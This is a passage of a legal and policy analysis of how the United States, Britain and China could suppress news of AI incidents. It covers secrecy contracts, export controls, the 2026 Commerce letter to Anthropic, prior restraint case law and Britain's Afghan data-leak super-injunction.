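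A company can agree by contract to secrecy that no statute could impose on it. Everyone who receives a security clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review as he had promised. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified, but the court still let it take all his profits from the book.

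A standard clause in defence contracts forbids the contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval, which the contractor should request at least ten business days ahead. The exceptions are information already in the public domain and some basic research. The clause is meant for contracts where the work may generate sensitive information, which would include many AI contracts. If an agent built for the Pentagon went wrong during that work, the developer could not lawfully publish an account of it without approval, even if none of the information was classified. The same company could publish freely about an identical failure in its consumer product.

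Less is public about agreements to test models. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 but did not publish the terms. Some of the secrecy in such agreements protects the company. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate law from the one used against Ding, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without authorisation. A federal tester who thinks the public should know about a model's abilities can therefore be prosecuted for revealing them, even if the developer is free to announce them.

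Employers also silence their staff. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, under terms that put their vested shares at risk, until a public outcry in May 2024 led it to drop the practice. A government cannot enforce these private agreements, but it benefits from them whenever it persuades a company to keep quiet, because most of the staff who could contradict the company have agreed not to.

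### How export controls work

In 2026, export rules came closer than any other US power to controlling AI developers directly. They cover the transfer of goods and know-how to foreigners, including unclassified information that a private company produced. For example, they might apply if an engineer at an American AI laboratory explained exactly how an intruder copied their model's weights to a French colleague who works in the same office on a visa.

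The engineer must ask whether export control rules cover the explanation. They cover nearly everything made in the United States, but *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), excludes newspapers, published information and any information that is not "technology". Technology means, roughly, the know-how required to develop, produce or use a product. Detailed notes on how the model was trained probably qualify, but the sentence "someone stole our model last week" does not.

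Talking can count as exporting. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation or a look at a screen is enough. A colleague on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person for this purpose, but a permanent resident does not.

An export needs a licence only if the item is on the department's control list for that country, the rules restrict the recipient or purpose, or the department has told the exporter individually that it needs one. Most ordinary know-how can go to a French citizen without a licence. The control list covers some technology for developing intrusion software, but it exempts vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents so that researchers can share details of an attack across borders.

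Finally, the engineer could avoid the licence rules by publishing. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the rules don't cover unclassified technology or software that anyone may obtain and pass on, and posting it on a public website counts. The main exceptions are certain encryption software and computer files for making guns. An engineer may therefore need a licence to tell one French engineer a technical secret, but not to tell the entire world. This makes export controls a poor tool for hiding an incident. They cannot cover the news that it happened, and a company can escape them by revealing the technical details to everybody.

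### The letter of 12 June 2026

The US government's most dramatic use of export controls on AI restricted access to two models and did not try to hide anything. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with its most dangerous abilities reduced. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

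The order came quickly because it took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which the export bureau can send to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for particular dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that the government does not make them public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments all have a say in ordinary licence applications.

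The legal basis was new and contestable. Mayer Brown identified two grounds in the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that risk ending up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick cited the military intelligence risk. The department had never treated a model as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. In the letter, the department assumed it already had a power over remote access that a bill before Congress would have given it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the emerging-technology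 statute requires, and what evidence it had (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, saying that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models were available again on 1 July.

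Anthropic spoke publicly throughout those 18 days, while the government said little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the evening the letter arrived, the company gave the time of delivery, complained that the letter contained no specifics, described what it believed to be the cause (a reported way round Fable's safeguards) and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. None of the published accounts of the letter mentions an order to keep quiet. The power governed who could use the models and left the company free to discuss the dispute publicly.

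An access order can still affect what outsiders learn. While the models were off, nobody outside the company could check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards had failed only in trivial ways. The ban also covered foreign employees, who make up more than half of the researchers at the leading companies, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026). During an incident, an order like this would deny model access to many of the people best able to explain what happened. The same paper notes that the letter covered only two named models and not their successors, which staff could apparently keep using.

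### Pressure without an order

The June episode matters for secrecy mainly because other companies saw it. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relayed Bloomberg's account of the letter. When asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer gave its newest models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and shared the partners' names with officials.

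In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, and argues that the dispute showed the industry how far the administration would go when a company refuses its demands.

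A developer that had watched those demands would hesitate to refuse a request to hold back news of a theft, even though none of the demands was for silence about an incident. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress speech they dislike, but a company has to be willing to sue to use that protection. Officials may still ask and persuade, and it is hard to tell whether a polite phone call from someone who controls a company's licences is persuasion or coercion.

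### Britain

British secrecy law is harsher than American law on insiders and, for most AI incidents, about as weak on outsiders. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work, even if the disclosure does no damage. Ministers can extend that duty to anyone whose work is connected with the services by serving them a notice, which lasts five years and can be renewed. An evaluator at a private AI company who worked alongside GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could receive one.

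The Act punishes other officials and government contractors for damaging disclosures about defence, international relations or crime. The crime category includes information whose release would be likely to lead to an offence, so a tester at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government, could probably break the Act by publishing a working method for making a model attack hospitals. The maximum sentence is two years. A journalist can also be guilty of publishing information that an official leaked or shared in confidence, if the journalist knew that publishing it would be damaging. The Act does not cover an employee who reveals what a private developer found in its own tests, with no official involved.

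The National Security Act 2023 covers private information, but only when a foreign state is involved. It created an offence of obtaining or disclosing "protected information", punishable by up to life imprisonment. Information is protected if access to it is restricted to safeguard the United Kingdom's interests, or if it would be reasonable to expect such a restriction. It need not belong to the government. A separate offence covers trade secrets, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, and would fit stolen model weights well. Both offences require that the person acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one, and knows or ought to know of the link. An employee who takes evidence of a hushed-up incident to a British newspaper would not normally meet that condition, but one who posts stolen weights on behalf of a foreign intelligence service would. Neither Act gives the accused a public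 interest defence.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides a closer equivalent of the FBI's gagged letters. Ministers can order a telecommunications company to maintain the technical ability to hand over users' data, and the company needs permission to reveal that the order exists. News organisations learned in February 2025 that Apple had received such an order, and Apple could not confirm it. As with the FBI's letters, the duty of silence covers the government's demand and would not stop the company announcing that someone had broken into its systems.

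For the press, Britain relies on a voluntary system. The Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, whose members come from government departments and news organisations, publishes five standing notices, usually called DSMA notices and formerly D-notices. They ask editors to seek advice before publishing details about military operations and capabilities, weapons systems, special forces and intelligence methods, sensitive sites, and people who work in sensitive jobs. The committee's secretary advises editors who call and sometimes writes to all editors about a particular story. Editors have no legal duty to follow the advice, and doing so does not give them immunity.

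In March 2018, after the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, the secretary asked editors not to identify intelligence staff associated with him. Most of the British press complied, but websites in other countries named a man anyway.

None of the five notices is about AI, and the escape of an agent from a commercial laboratory would not obviously fall under any of them. The notice on intelligence methods would cover a model that government hackers use, or a theft in which investigators' techniques could be exposed. But a British notice would have no influence over the American companies and websites most likely to break the story, so it could delay the news in London newspapers by perhaps a few hours.

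### China

Chinese law applies directly to private companies, and it is explicit about software flaws. In July 2021, three government bodies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued rules on flaws in network products, effective that September. A company that makes hardware or software must report any flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless the maker agrees to the early release and they report it to the ministries. They also may not exaggerate the danger, publish tools for exploiting the flaw, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad other than the product's maker. During major state events, they may not publish at all without the police ministry's consent.

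In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of programs worldwide. The engineer reported it privately to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as is customary in the field. The next month China's industry ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

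These rules restrict developers more now that models find thousands of flaws. A Chinese developer whose model discovers a flaw in someone else's program may not simply announce it, and could break the rules by publishing an account of what the model did that included the details. If an intruder copied a model's weights through a flaw in the developer's own software, the developer would have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days and could not make it public until it had fixed it. The rules thus require a delay like the one Anthropic and Google practise voluntarily, but they also give the state the information while everyone else waits, and nothing in them stops the state from using the flaw.

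China's Law on Guarding State Secrets is vaguer and reaches further. The legislature revised it in February 2024, with effect from 1 May. It defines state secrets as matters affecting national security and interests that officials have, by legal procedure, restricted to a limited group for a limited time. The listed subjects include defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology, and the information need not have come from the government. National or provincial secrecy authorities decide unclear cases. Companies and citizens, as well as officials, must keep state secrets. Operators of online networks must stop the spread of suspected secrets and report them, so a Chinese social media company would have to remove posts about an AI incident once it had reason to think officials had made it a secret. The 2024 revision also added a category of "work secrets",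 for matters that are not state secrets but whose leak would harm the work of state bodies.

In 2010 a Beijing court used this law to punish the sale of commercial information, sentencing Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database about Chinese oil wells. His supporters said that the authorities had classified the data only after the sale. If officials can do that with oil data, an engineer at a Chinese AI company cannot safely assume that an incident is legal to publish just because it embarrasses only the company. The threat would deter the engineer even if officials never classified the incident, because the engineer has no reliable way of knowing beforehand whether they will.

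### Who could be silenced about what

The table shows which states have a statute they could use to stop a private company from publishing. It does not cover court orders. "Persuasion" includes pressure from officials who control licences or contracts.

| What the company wants to announce | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agents escaped a test | Persuasion | Persuasion | State secrets law, if officials classify it |
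| Its own tests found that a model can hack | Persuasion | Persuasion | State secrets law, if officials classify it |
| Government testers told it that the model can hack | Classification, if the tests are classified | Official Secrets Act, if the tests were shared in confidence and disclosure is damaging | State secrets law |
| Someone stole its model's weights | Persuasion for the theft; classification for what investigators told it | Persuasion for the theft; Official Secrets Act for some of what investigators told it | State secrets law, if officials classify it |
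| An unpatched flaw in widely used software | Persuasion | Persuasion | 2021 rules, until there is a fix |
| Nuclear weapon details that its model produced | Atomic Energy Act | Partly, under nuclear security law | State secrets law |
| A failure during secret work for the military | Classification and contract | Official Secrets Act and contract | State secrets law |

Statutes in the United States and Britain let the government silence a company mainly about information the state has given it or work the state has paid it to do. They give the government almost no such power over events that AI companies discover on their own, including the July break-in, the visa forms and every near miss that no official has heard about. A theft of weights is partly covered. The fact of the theft is the company's own information, but the most sensitive details, who did it and how investigators know, will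 often come from the government, which can keep them secret without suppressing the rest.

This makes the company's own attitude decisive in the United States and the United Kingdom. A developer that wants to publish can, unless it has signed away the right or fears what officials might do to its next product. Both countries' statutes are weakest against such a company, but governments will more often deal with companies that would rather not publish and need no order to stay silent.

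## When will a court block publication?

Even if no secrecy law covers a company's information, a government can ask a judge to forbid its publication. Such an order, called a prior restraint, stops people from publishing, whereas a prosecution punishes them afterwards. American judges almost always refuse to issue such orders. European judges weigh the government's reasons case by case and sometimes allow a temporary ban. Nearly all the leading cases concern newspapers and books. No court seems to have ruled on a government's attempt to block news of an AI incident, so predictions about how a judge would treat one rely on analogy.

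### The American presumption

The American rule came from a dispute between a Minneapolis scandal sheet and the local police. In 1927 Jay Near's *Saturday Press* accused officials of protecting gangsters. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*, the police chief stopped vendors from selling the paper, and the county attorney then went to court to close it under a state law that treated scandalous newspapers as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1931 by five votes to four. MinnPost's *Rejecting prior restraint* (2016) recounts that the law was nearly repealed before the Court could rule on it, because the Minnesota house had voted for repeal and only the state senate kept it in force.

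In *Near v. Minnesota*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the main purpose of the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press was to prevent restraints on publication in advance. Officials whom the newspaper had wronged could sue for libel. The Minnesota law let a publisher escape closure by proving that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives, but the Court found that this did not make the law constitutional.

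In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government generally can't block publication in advance, but it left an exception for war. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that nobody would question a government's power to prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. An enemy submarine could use a sailing date to find and sink the ship, and no later ruling could undo that. Judges have since compared other secrets with troopship sailing dates.

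The government tested the exception in June 1971, when the New York Times began printing a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, one of its contributors, had copied. The Nixon administration obtained a temporary order stopping the series and also sued the Washington Post. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a joint opinion of about a page, the majority repeated that every prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and found that the government had not overcome it.

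All nine justices also wrote or joined separate opinions, so the case has no agreed test. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought judges could never block publication of news. William Brennan would have allowed an order only if publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, wrote the test that lawyers now usually quote, which requires the government to show that disclosure will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

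Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should not be published, and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests. Both still voted for the newspapers, so under their test a government can lose even if it is right that publication would be harmful.

White's opinion also contains most of what a government would quote in an AI case. He objected partly because Congress had passed no law authorising such orders, which suggests he might have accepted one under a suitable statute. He warned that prosecutors could still charge newspapers that had won the right to print. He added that if the Court had approved a ban for "grave and irreparable danger", the decision would have given other judges little guidance, because the documents would have stayed sealed. A ruling based on a classified assessment of a stolen AI model would have the same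 problem.

The temporary order kept the Times from printing for 15 days. Brennan thought even a short order was unconstitutional unless the government had already proved its case, but trial judges still issue such orders to give themselves time to read the evidence. An agency that wants only a week or two of silence about an AI incident might therefore get it by bringing a case it expects to lose.

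### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, a federal judge in Wisconsin granted the kind of order that the Supreme Court had refused. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, set out in 1978 to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and little scientific training. Morland (2005) describes reading encyclopedia articles, questioning physicists and touring six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, gave him $500 for travel. He saw how the design fit together after a veteran of the wartime bomb project made a casual remark about an encyclopedia drawing. Morland hoped that showing the bomb as an ordinary industrial product would help the case for disarmament. He and his editors also wanted to challenge the Atomic Energy Act in court.

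In February 1979 the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. They offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear, but the magazine refused. On 9 March, after hearing both sides, Judge Robert Warren ordered it not to publish the restricted parts until a fuller hearing later that month.

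The government argued that the information was "born secret". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explained that this required no leak and no official decision to classify anything. Morland could not publish even what he had worked out himself if it met the Act's definition and he had reason to believe it would hurt the United States or help a foreign country. The government also argued that it could restrict facts that were already public if someone combined them into something dangerous.

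The magazine's lawyers answered that any diligent reader could find the same material. Warren accepted that some of it was public but found that the central concepts were not, relying partly on a sworn statement from the physicist Hans Bethe. He did not think the article was a recipe, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," but he thought it might let a medium-sized country skip years of failed approaches. He saw no reason voters needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, and he stressed that this time Congress had passed a statute.

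The judge's main argument was that someone could later correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could correct the thermonuclear war that might result if he wrongly let it publish. He called this the "disparity of risk". He issued the injunction on 26 March and wrote that the danger would have justified it even without the statute.

Warren said that the case met Stewart's test, but this seems doubtful, because Stewart required damage that would surely follow and most of Warren's findings were about what the article *could* do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publication has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but Stewart's test would allow publication because the disaster is 99% likely not to happen. Many arguments for suppressing information about AI also rely on a small or unknown chance of enormous harm, so they succeed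 under Warren's reasoning and fail under Stewart's. But under Warren's reasoning, a frightening enough scenario can justify silencing almost anyone, and the judge has to rely largely on the government's own experts for the odds.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered both sides mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, but they did not agree to it. He made the offer in response to the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned him that the same conflict might arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering.

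### How the injunction collapsed

Morland and his editors refused security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy. They therefore could not attend the closed hearings, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there. Morland did not learn which three concepts the government considered secret until September, after the case had ended.

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which supported the magazine, found a government report about hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The government admitted that a second report, which officials had declassified by mistake, contained all three concepts. Both reports had been available for several years. In a second opinion, on 15 June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that a mistake by officials did not put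 a document in the public domain, particularly since the library had removed both reports once officials noticed. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as too vague to matter.

Then Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator explaining what he had deduced from public sources. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to use the letter. Another paper, the Madison Press Connection, printed it in full on 16 September. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped both cases the next day. *The Progressive* had by then spent $150,000 on lawyers. It published Morland's article in November.

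The government had spent six months suppressing a design in which Morland had misidentified part of the mechanism. He credits the case with helping him to correct the mistake. A stranger sent him a useful clipping while it was going on, and he worked out the rest from redacted court papers that he read afterwards. Scientists at a government laboratory complained to a Senate committee that officials' sworn statements had confirmed that his design was broadly right, which no outsider could otherwise have known.

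The appeal court never decided who was right. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* calls the case one of the few in American history in which a court blocked a story, but Warren's opinion doesn't bind other judges. Whether Congress can forbid people to publish a secret they worked out themselves remains open. The case does suggest that a trial judge who sees terrifying evidence, and has only days to test it, may block publication first and leave the legal question to a higher court. It also suggests that such an order fails once other people can work out the same secret. That took amateurs about a year in the 1970s, and anyone with a capable AI model could probably do it faster now.

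### Leaked documents

A journalist would probably learn of a hidden AI incident from someone who broke a law or a contract to disclose it. In the United States, the source's breach does not usually make the journalist liable. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. An unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, in which one talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, broadcast the tape, and the officials sued him. In 2001 the justices ruled for Vopper by six to three. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press summarised the ruling as protecting media that publish information of public concern and are blameless in the illegal interception.

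Justice Stephen Breyer, whose vote the majority needed, called the holding narrow and tied it to the facts, including the apparent threat of violence. The majority expressly left open whether the same protection covers trade secrets. The case concerned a lawsuit filed after the broadcast, so it does not by itself settle when a judge may block publication in advance.

A leaked memo showing that a developer had concealed an agent's escape fits *Bartnicki* well, because the public has an obvious interest in it. A leaked description of how the company trains its models is much closer to a trade secret, a category the justices did not rule on. A reporter who helped an employee break into the company's files would bear some blame, and the ruling does not protect the employee in any case.

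### Is computer code speech?

A government might want to stop someone from publishing software, and American courts have disagreed about how far the First Amendment covers software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish the program or the academic paper that explained it. He sued, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

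The court reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, as economists draw graphs, and that a computer cannot use it until another program has translated it. The government replied that code, unlike a recipe or a manual, makes a machine do something. The judges rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel constitutional protection. They then applied the Supreme Court's three conditions for any system of licensing speech. A restraint must last only for a short, stated time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The export rules failed all three, since an application referred to the President could wait indefinitely and no judge could review a refusal.

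The *Bernstein* decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the full court never ruled. In 2001 another appeal court, in New York, upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code could be speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

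Model weights are harder to defend as speech than the Snuffle source code. They are billions of numbers, which no person can read the way a programmer reads code, and a computer can run them almost directly. Publishing weights has some scientific value because researchers study them to learn how models work, but a judge could easily conclude that they are mostly a machine.

Two rulings in 2025 made it easier to treat an AI system as a product that officials may regulate, though neither weakened the presumption against blocking the news. In January the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app, to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices applied a less strict test than the one for bans on particular messages, and they accepted the government's prediction that China might exploit the app's data. In May a federal judge in Florida,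 in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### The European test and *Spycatcher*

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to publish but also lists reasons for restricting it. Judges ask whether a law authorises the restriction and whether it serves a legitimate aim, such as national security or protecting information received in confidence. They then ask whether it is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing need and goes no further than that need requires (proportionality).

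Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, sets a similar test. The committee that interprets the treaty said in 2011 that a government must show a direct and immediate connection between the publication and the threat, which is close to Stewart's language. The covenant has little legal effect in the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, because the United States ratified it on terms that keep American courts from applying it directly, and China has signed but not ratified it.

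European judges examine prior restraints closely but do not presume them invalid. They set out this approach in a 1991 case about *Spycatcher*, the memoir that was Bostrom's example of a ban that backfired. Its author, Peter Wright, was a retired officer of the British security service MI5 who had moved to Australia. He alleged, among other things, that colleagues had illegally bugged embassies and plotted against a prime minister. The government sued in Australia to stop the book. When the Observer and the Guardian reported some of the allegations in June 1986, the government obtained court orders in London that forbade them to print any more until a full trial.

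In July 1987 a publisher released the book in the United States, where the Pentagon Papers case had left no realistic chance of a ban. British travellers brought copies home, and the government did not try to stop them. Britain's highest court still voted three to two to keep the ban on the two newspapers, and did not lift it until October 1988.

The European Court of Human Rights assessed the ban separately before and after 30 July 1987, the day of that vote. By 14 votes to 10, it found the earlier period justified, because the material might have harmed MI5 and the government deserved a trial before the material became public. It unanimously found that the later period violated Article 10. By then anyone could buy the book abroad, and the government's purpose had shifted from keeping information secret to protecting MI5's reputation and discouraging other officers from writing memoirs.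 The court held that these aims did not justify stopping newspapers from covering a matter of public interest. It added that news is "a perishable commodity", so even a short delay can make it worthless.

Warren had asked whether officials had properly released the reports at Los Alamos. The European judges asked whether the information was still secret in practice. That is the more sensible question, because a foreign government can use a bomb design even if a librarian shelved it by mistake.

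British orders reach further than American ones in one respect. In England, an editor who knows of an order against one newspaper and deliberately defeats its purpose can be in contempt of court, whereas the Washington Post could start printing the Pentagon Papers after a judge had stopped the New York Times. An English judge can also forbid anyone to mention that the order exists, which is called a super-injunction.

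### Three publications about one theft

The invented case of the stolen hacking model, with police watching one copy on a rented server, shows how these rules might apply.

Suppose a newspaper wants to report only that the theft happened. An American judge would almost certainly let it. Officials fear that the report would alert the thief, who would then move the copy. That harm would be direct and immediate, but losing a lead is less serious than losing a troopship, unless officials can show that the thief is about to use the model in a serious attack. Even then, a judge would have good reason to restrict only the mention of the server, and only for days. If the newspaper's source had leaked a confidential memo, *Bartnicki* would help the newspaper. A British judge could more easily stop the whole story for a short time, since preventing crime is a legitimate aim under Article 10. The government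 would still have to explain why leaving out the server was not enough, and its case would fail once an American website ran the story.

A description of a dangerous technique is closer to Morland's article. The newspaper might have prompts that make the stolen model write working attacks on hospital systems, or a laboratory method from a different model for making a virus more lethal. The Atomic Energy Act covers neither subject, so the government would have to overcome White's objection that Congress had not authorized such an order. Warren thought he could issue one without a statute, and in the virus case many judges would probably agree, however they read Stewart's requirement that disclosure would "surely" cause the harm. The case for banning the hospital prompts is weaker because hospitals and their suppliers can fix some of the flaws. Under Article 10, a ban would be hard to justify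 beyond the time needed for repairs. In either country, the order should cover only the steps, as Warren's covered only the technical passages, and leave the paper free to report that a model can do this. If the same technique already works on models that anyone can download, a ban would protect little.

If somebody wants to post the weights themselves, the developer is better placed than the government to stop them. It can ask a court to protect its trade secrets, and it might claim copyright, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. White noted that a judge can stop a newspaper from printing someone else's copyrighted work. In California, the DVD industry won a trade secret injunction against people who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, but an appeal court threw it out in 2004 because there was too little evidence that the program's contents were still secret when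 the judge issued the order.

The government would find it hardest to block a developer from publishing its own weights. Because there would be no theft or breach of confidence, it would need either a statute or a judge willing to apply Warren's reasoning to model weights. A carefully written law with time limits and quick court review would have a reasonable chance of surviving, because judges have been more willing to restrict the function of software than the content of an article. A private letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June would be much easier to challenge if it forbade publication, because that letter set no end date and left the company to seek court review itself.

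In all of these cases, the government has to learn of the plan to publish in time to ask a court to stop it. *The Progressive* sent its manuscript to the government and waited before publishing. A thief with a copy of a model's weights would upload them without notice, and a judge could do very little afterward.

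## What happened when Britain hid a data leak behind a court order?

On 1 September 2023 an English judge granted the Ministry of Defence a super-injunction that lasted more than 22 months. It barred anyone who knew of it from revealing that it existed, or that the ministry had leaked the personal details of thousands of Afghans who wanted to move to Britain. The leak did not involve AI, but this is probably the best-documented modern case of a government suppressing news of a breach, because the judges published their reasoning afterwards and two parliamentary committees investigated.

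### The spreadsheet

The Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy opened in April 2021 for people whose work with British forces had put them in danger. The Ministry of Defence expected to move about 4,000 people. The Taliban took power that August, and the ministry has since received about 200,000 applications, according to David Williams, its top civil servant at the time, in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The ministry tracked the applications in spreadsheets on shared sites.

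In February 2022 an official emailed one of these spreadsheets to a trusted contact outside government to help check who was eligible. The file appeared to list about 150 applicants but contained hidden data on more than 18,500 others, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), which summarises the Defence Committee's findings. Under government guidance, staff were already supposed to check for hidden rows before sharing a file. Three months after the email, the ministry introduced a proper casework system.

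Nobody in government noticed the leak for 18 months. On 14 August 2023, an anonymous user posted ten applicants' details in a Facebook group and claimed to have 33,000 lines of data. A volunteer who helps Afghans with their applications warned officials, and caseworkers in Pakistan told her there was no cause for concern. Journalists from the Daily Mail and the media company Global contacted the ministry over the next eight days.

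Published figures for the leak differ, mostly because they count different things. The spreadsheet had about 33,000 lines. Rimmer (2025), in *The Independent Policy Review*, linked these lines to about 18,800 main applicants and details of their families. The committees' figures of 18,700 and "more than 18,500" describe the same group. The High Court's press summary, *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), gives the number of applicants as more than 33,000, apparently by counting lines as people. Hasrat (2026), in *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans' data*, takes 25,000 from a Financial Times account of the Defence Committee's report. AfghanEvac's summary uses 25,000 only for the ministry's backlog of cases in July 2025, so the newspaper may have mistaken the backlog for the size of the leak. The Court of Appeal thought that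 80,000 to 100,000 people, including relatives, would be in danger if the Taliban obtained the data.

### How the super-injunction worked

Both media companies agreed not to publish once officials had explained the danger. The defence secretary still applied for an injunction, because other newspapers might get the story and officials wanted an order ready to serve on them. A DSMA notice would not have been legally binding on editors.

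The judge on duty, Mr Justice Robin Knowles, decided that a super-injunction was necessary, although the ministry had not asked for one. Reporters who hear of an ordinary injunction will try to find out what the government is hiding, and they may succeed. A super-injunction guards against this by forbidding anyone to mention the order itself.

Knowles made the order *contra mundum*, or "against the world", so in practice it bound everyone who had notice of it. The ministry had to tell reporters about the order to silence them, which confirmed that there was a story. Anyone who then published it would be in contempt of court. The ministry kept a list of the people it had told, but other departments could add names, and an official later admitted that the paperwork was probably imperfect.

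English judges are supposed to grant super-injunctions very rarely. Guidance from 2011 reserves them mainly for short periods when an applicant needs to serve an order on someone who might publish if tipped off. In *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown* (Chamberlain, 2023), the judge who took over the case wrote that its super-injunction was, as far as the court knew, the first ever granted against the whole world. He found one earlier case involving a risk to life, a news blackout about British hostages held by Somali pirates, and the only record of it he could find was a BBC article.

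Mr Justice Martin Chamberlain amended the order to make clear that no court can restrict what members of Parliament say in the chamber, but he pointed out that they could not ask about something they had never heard of.

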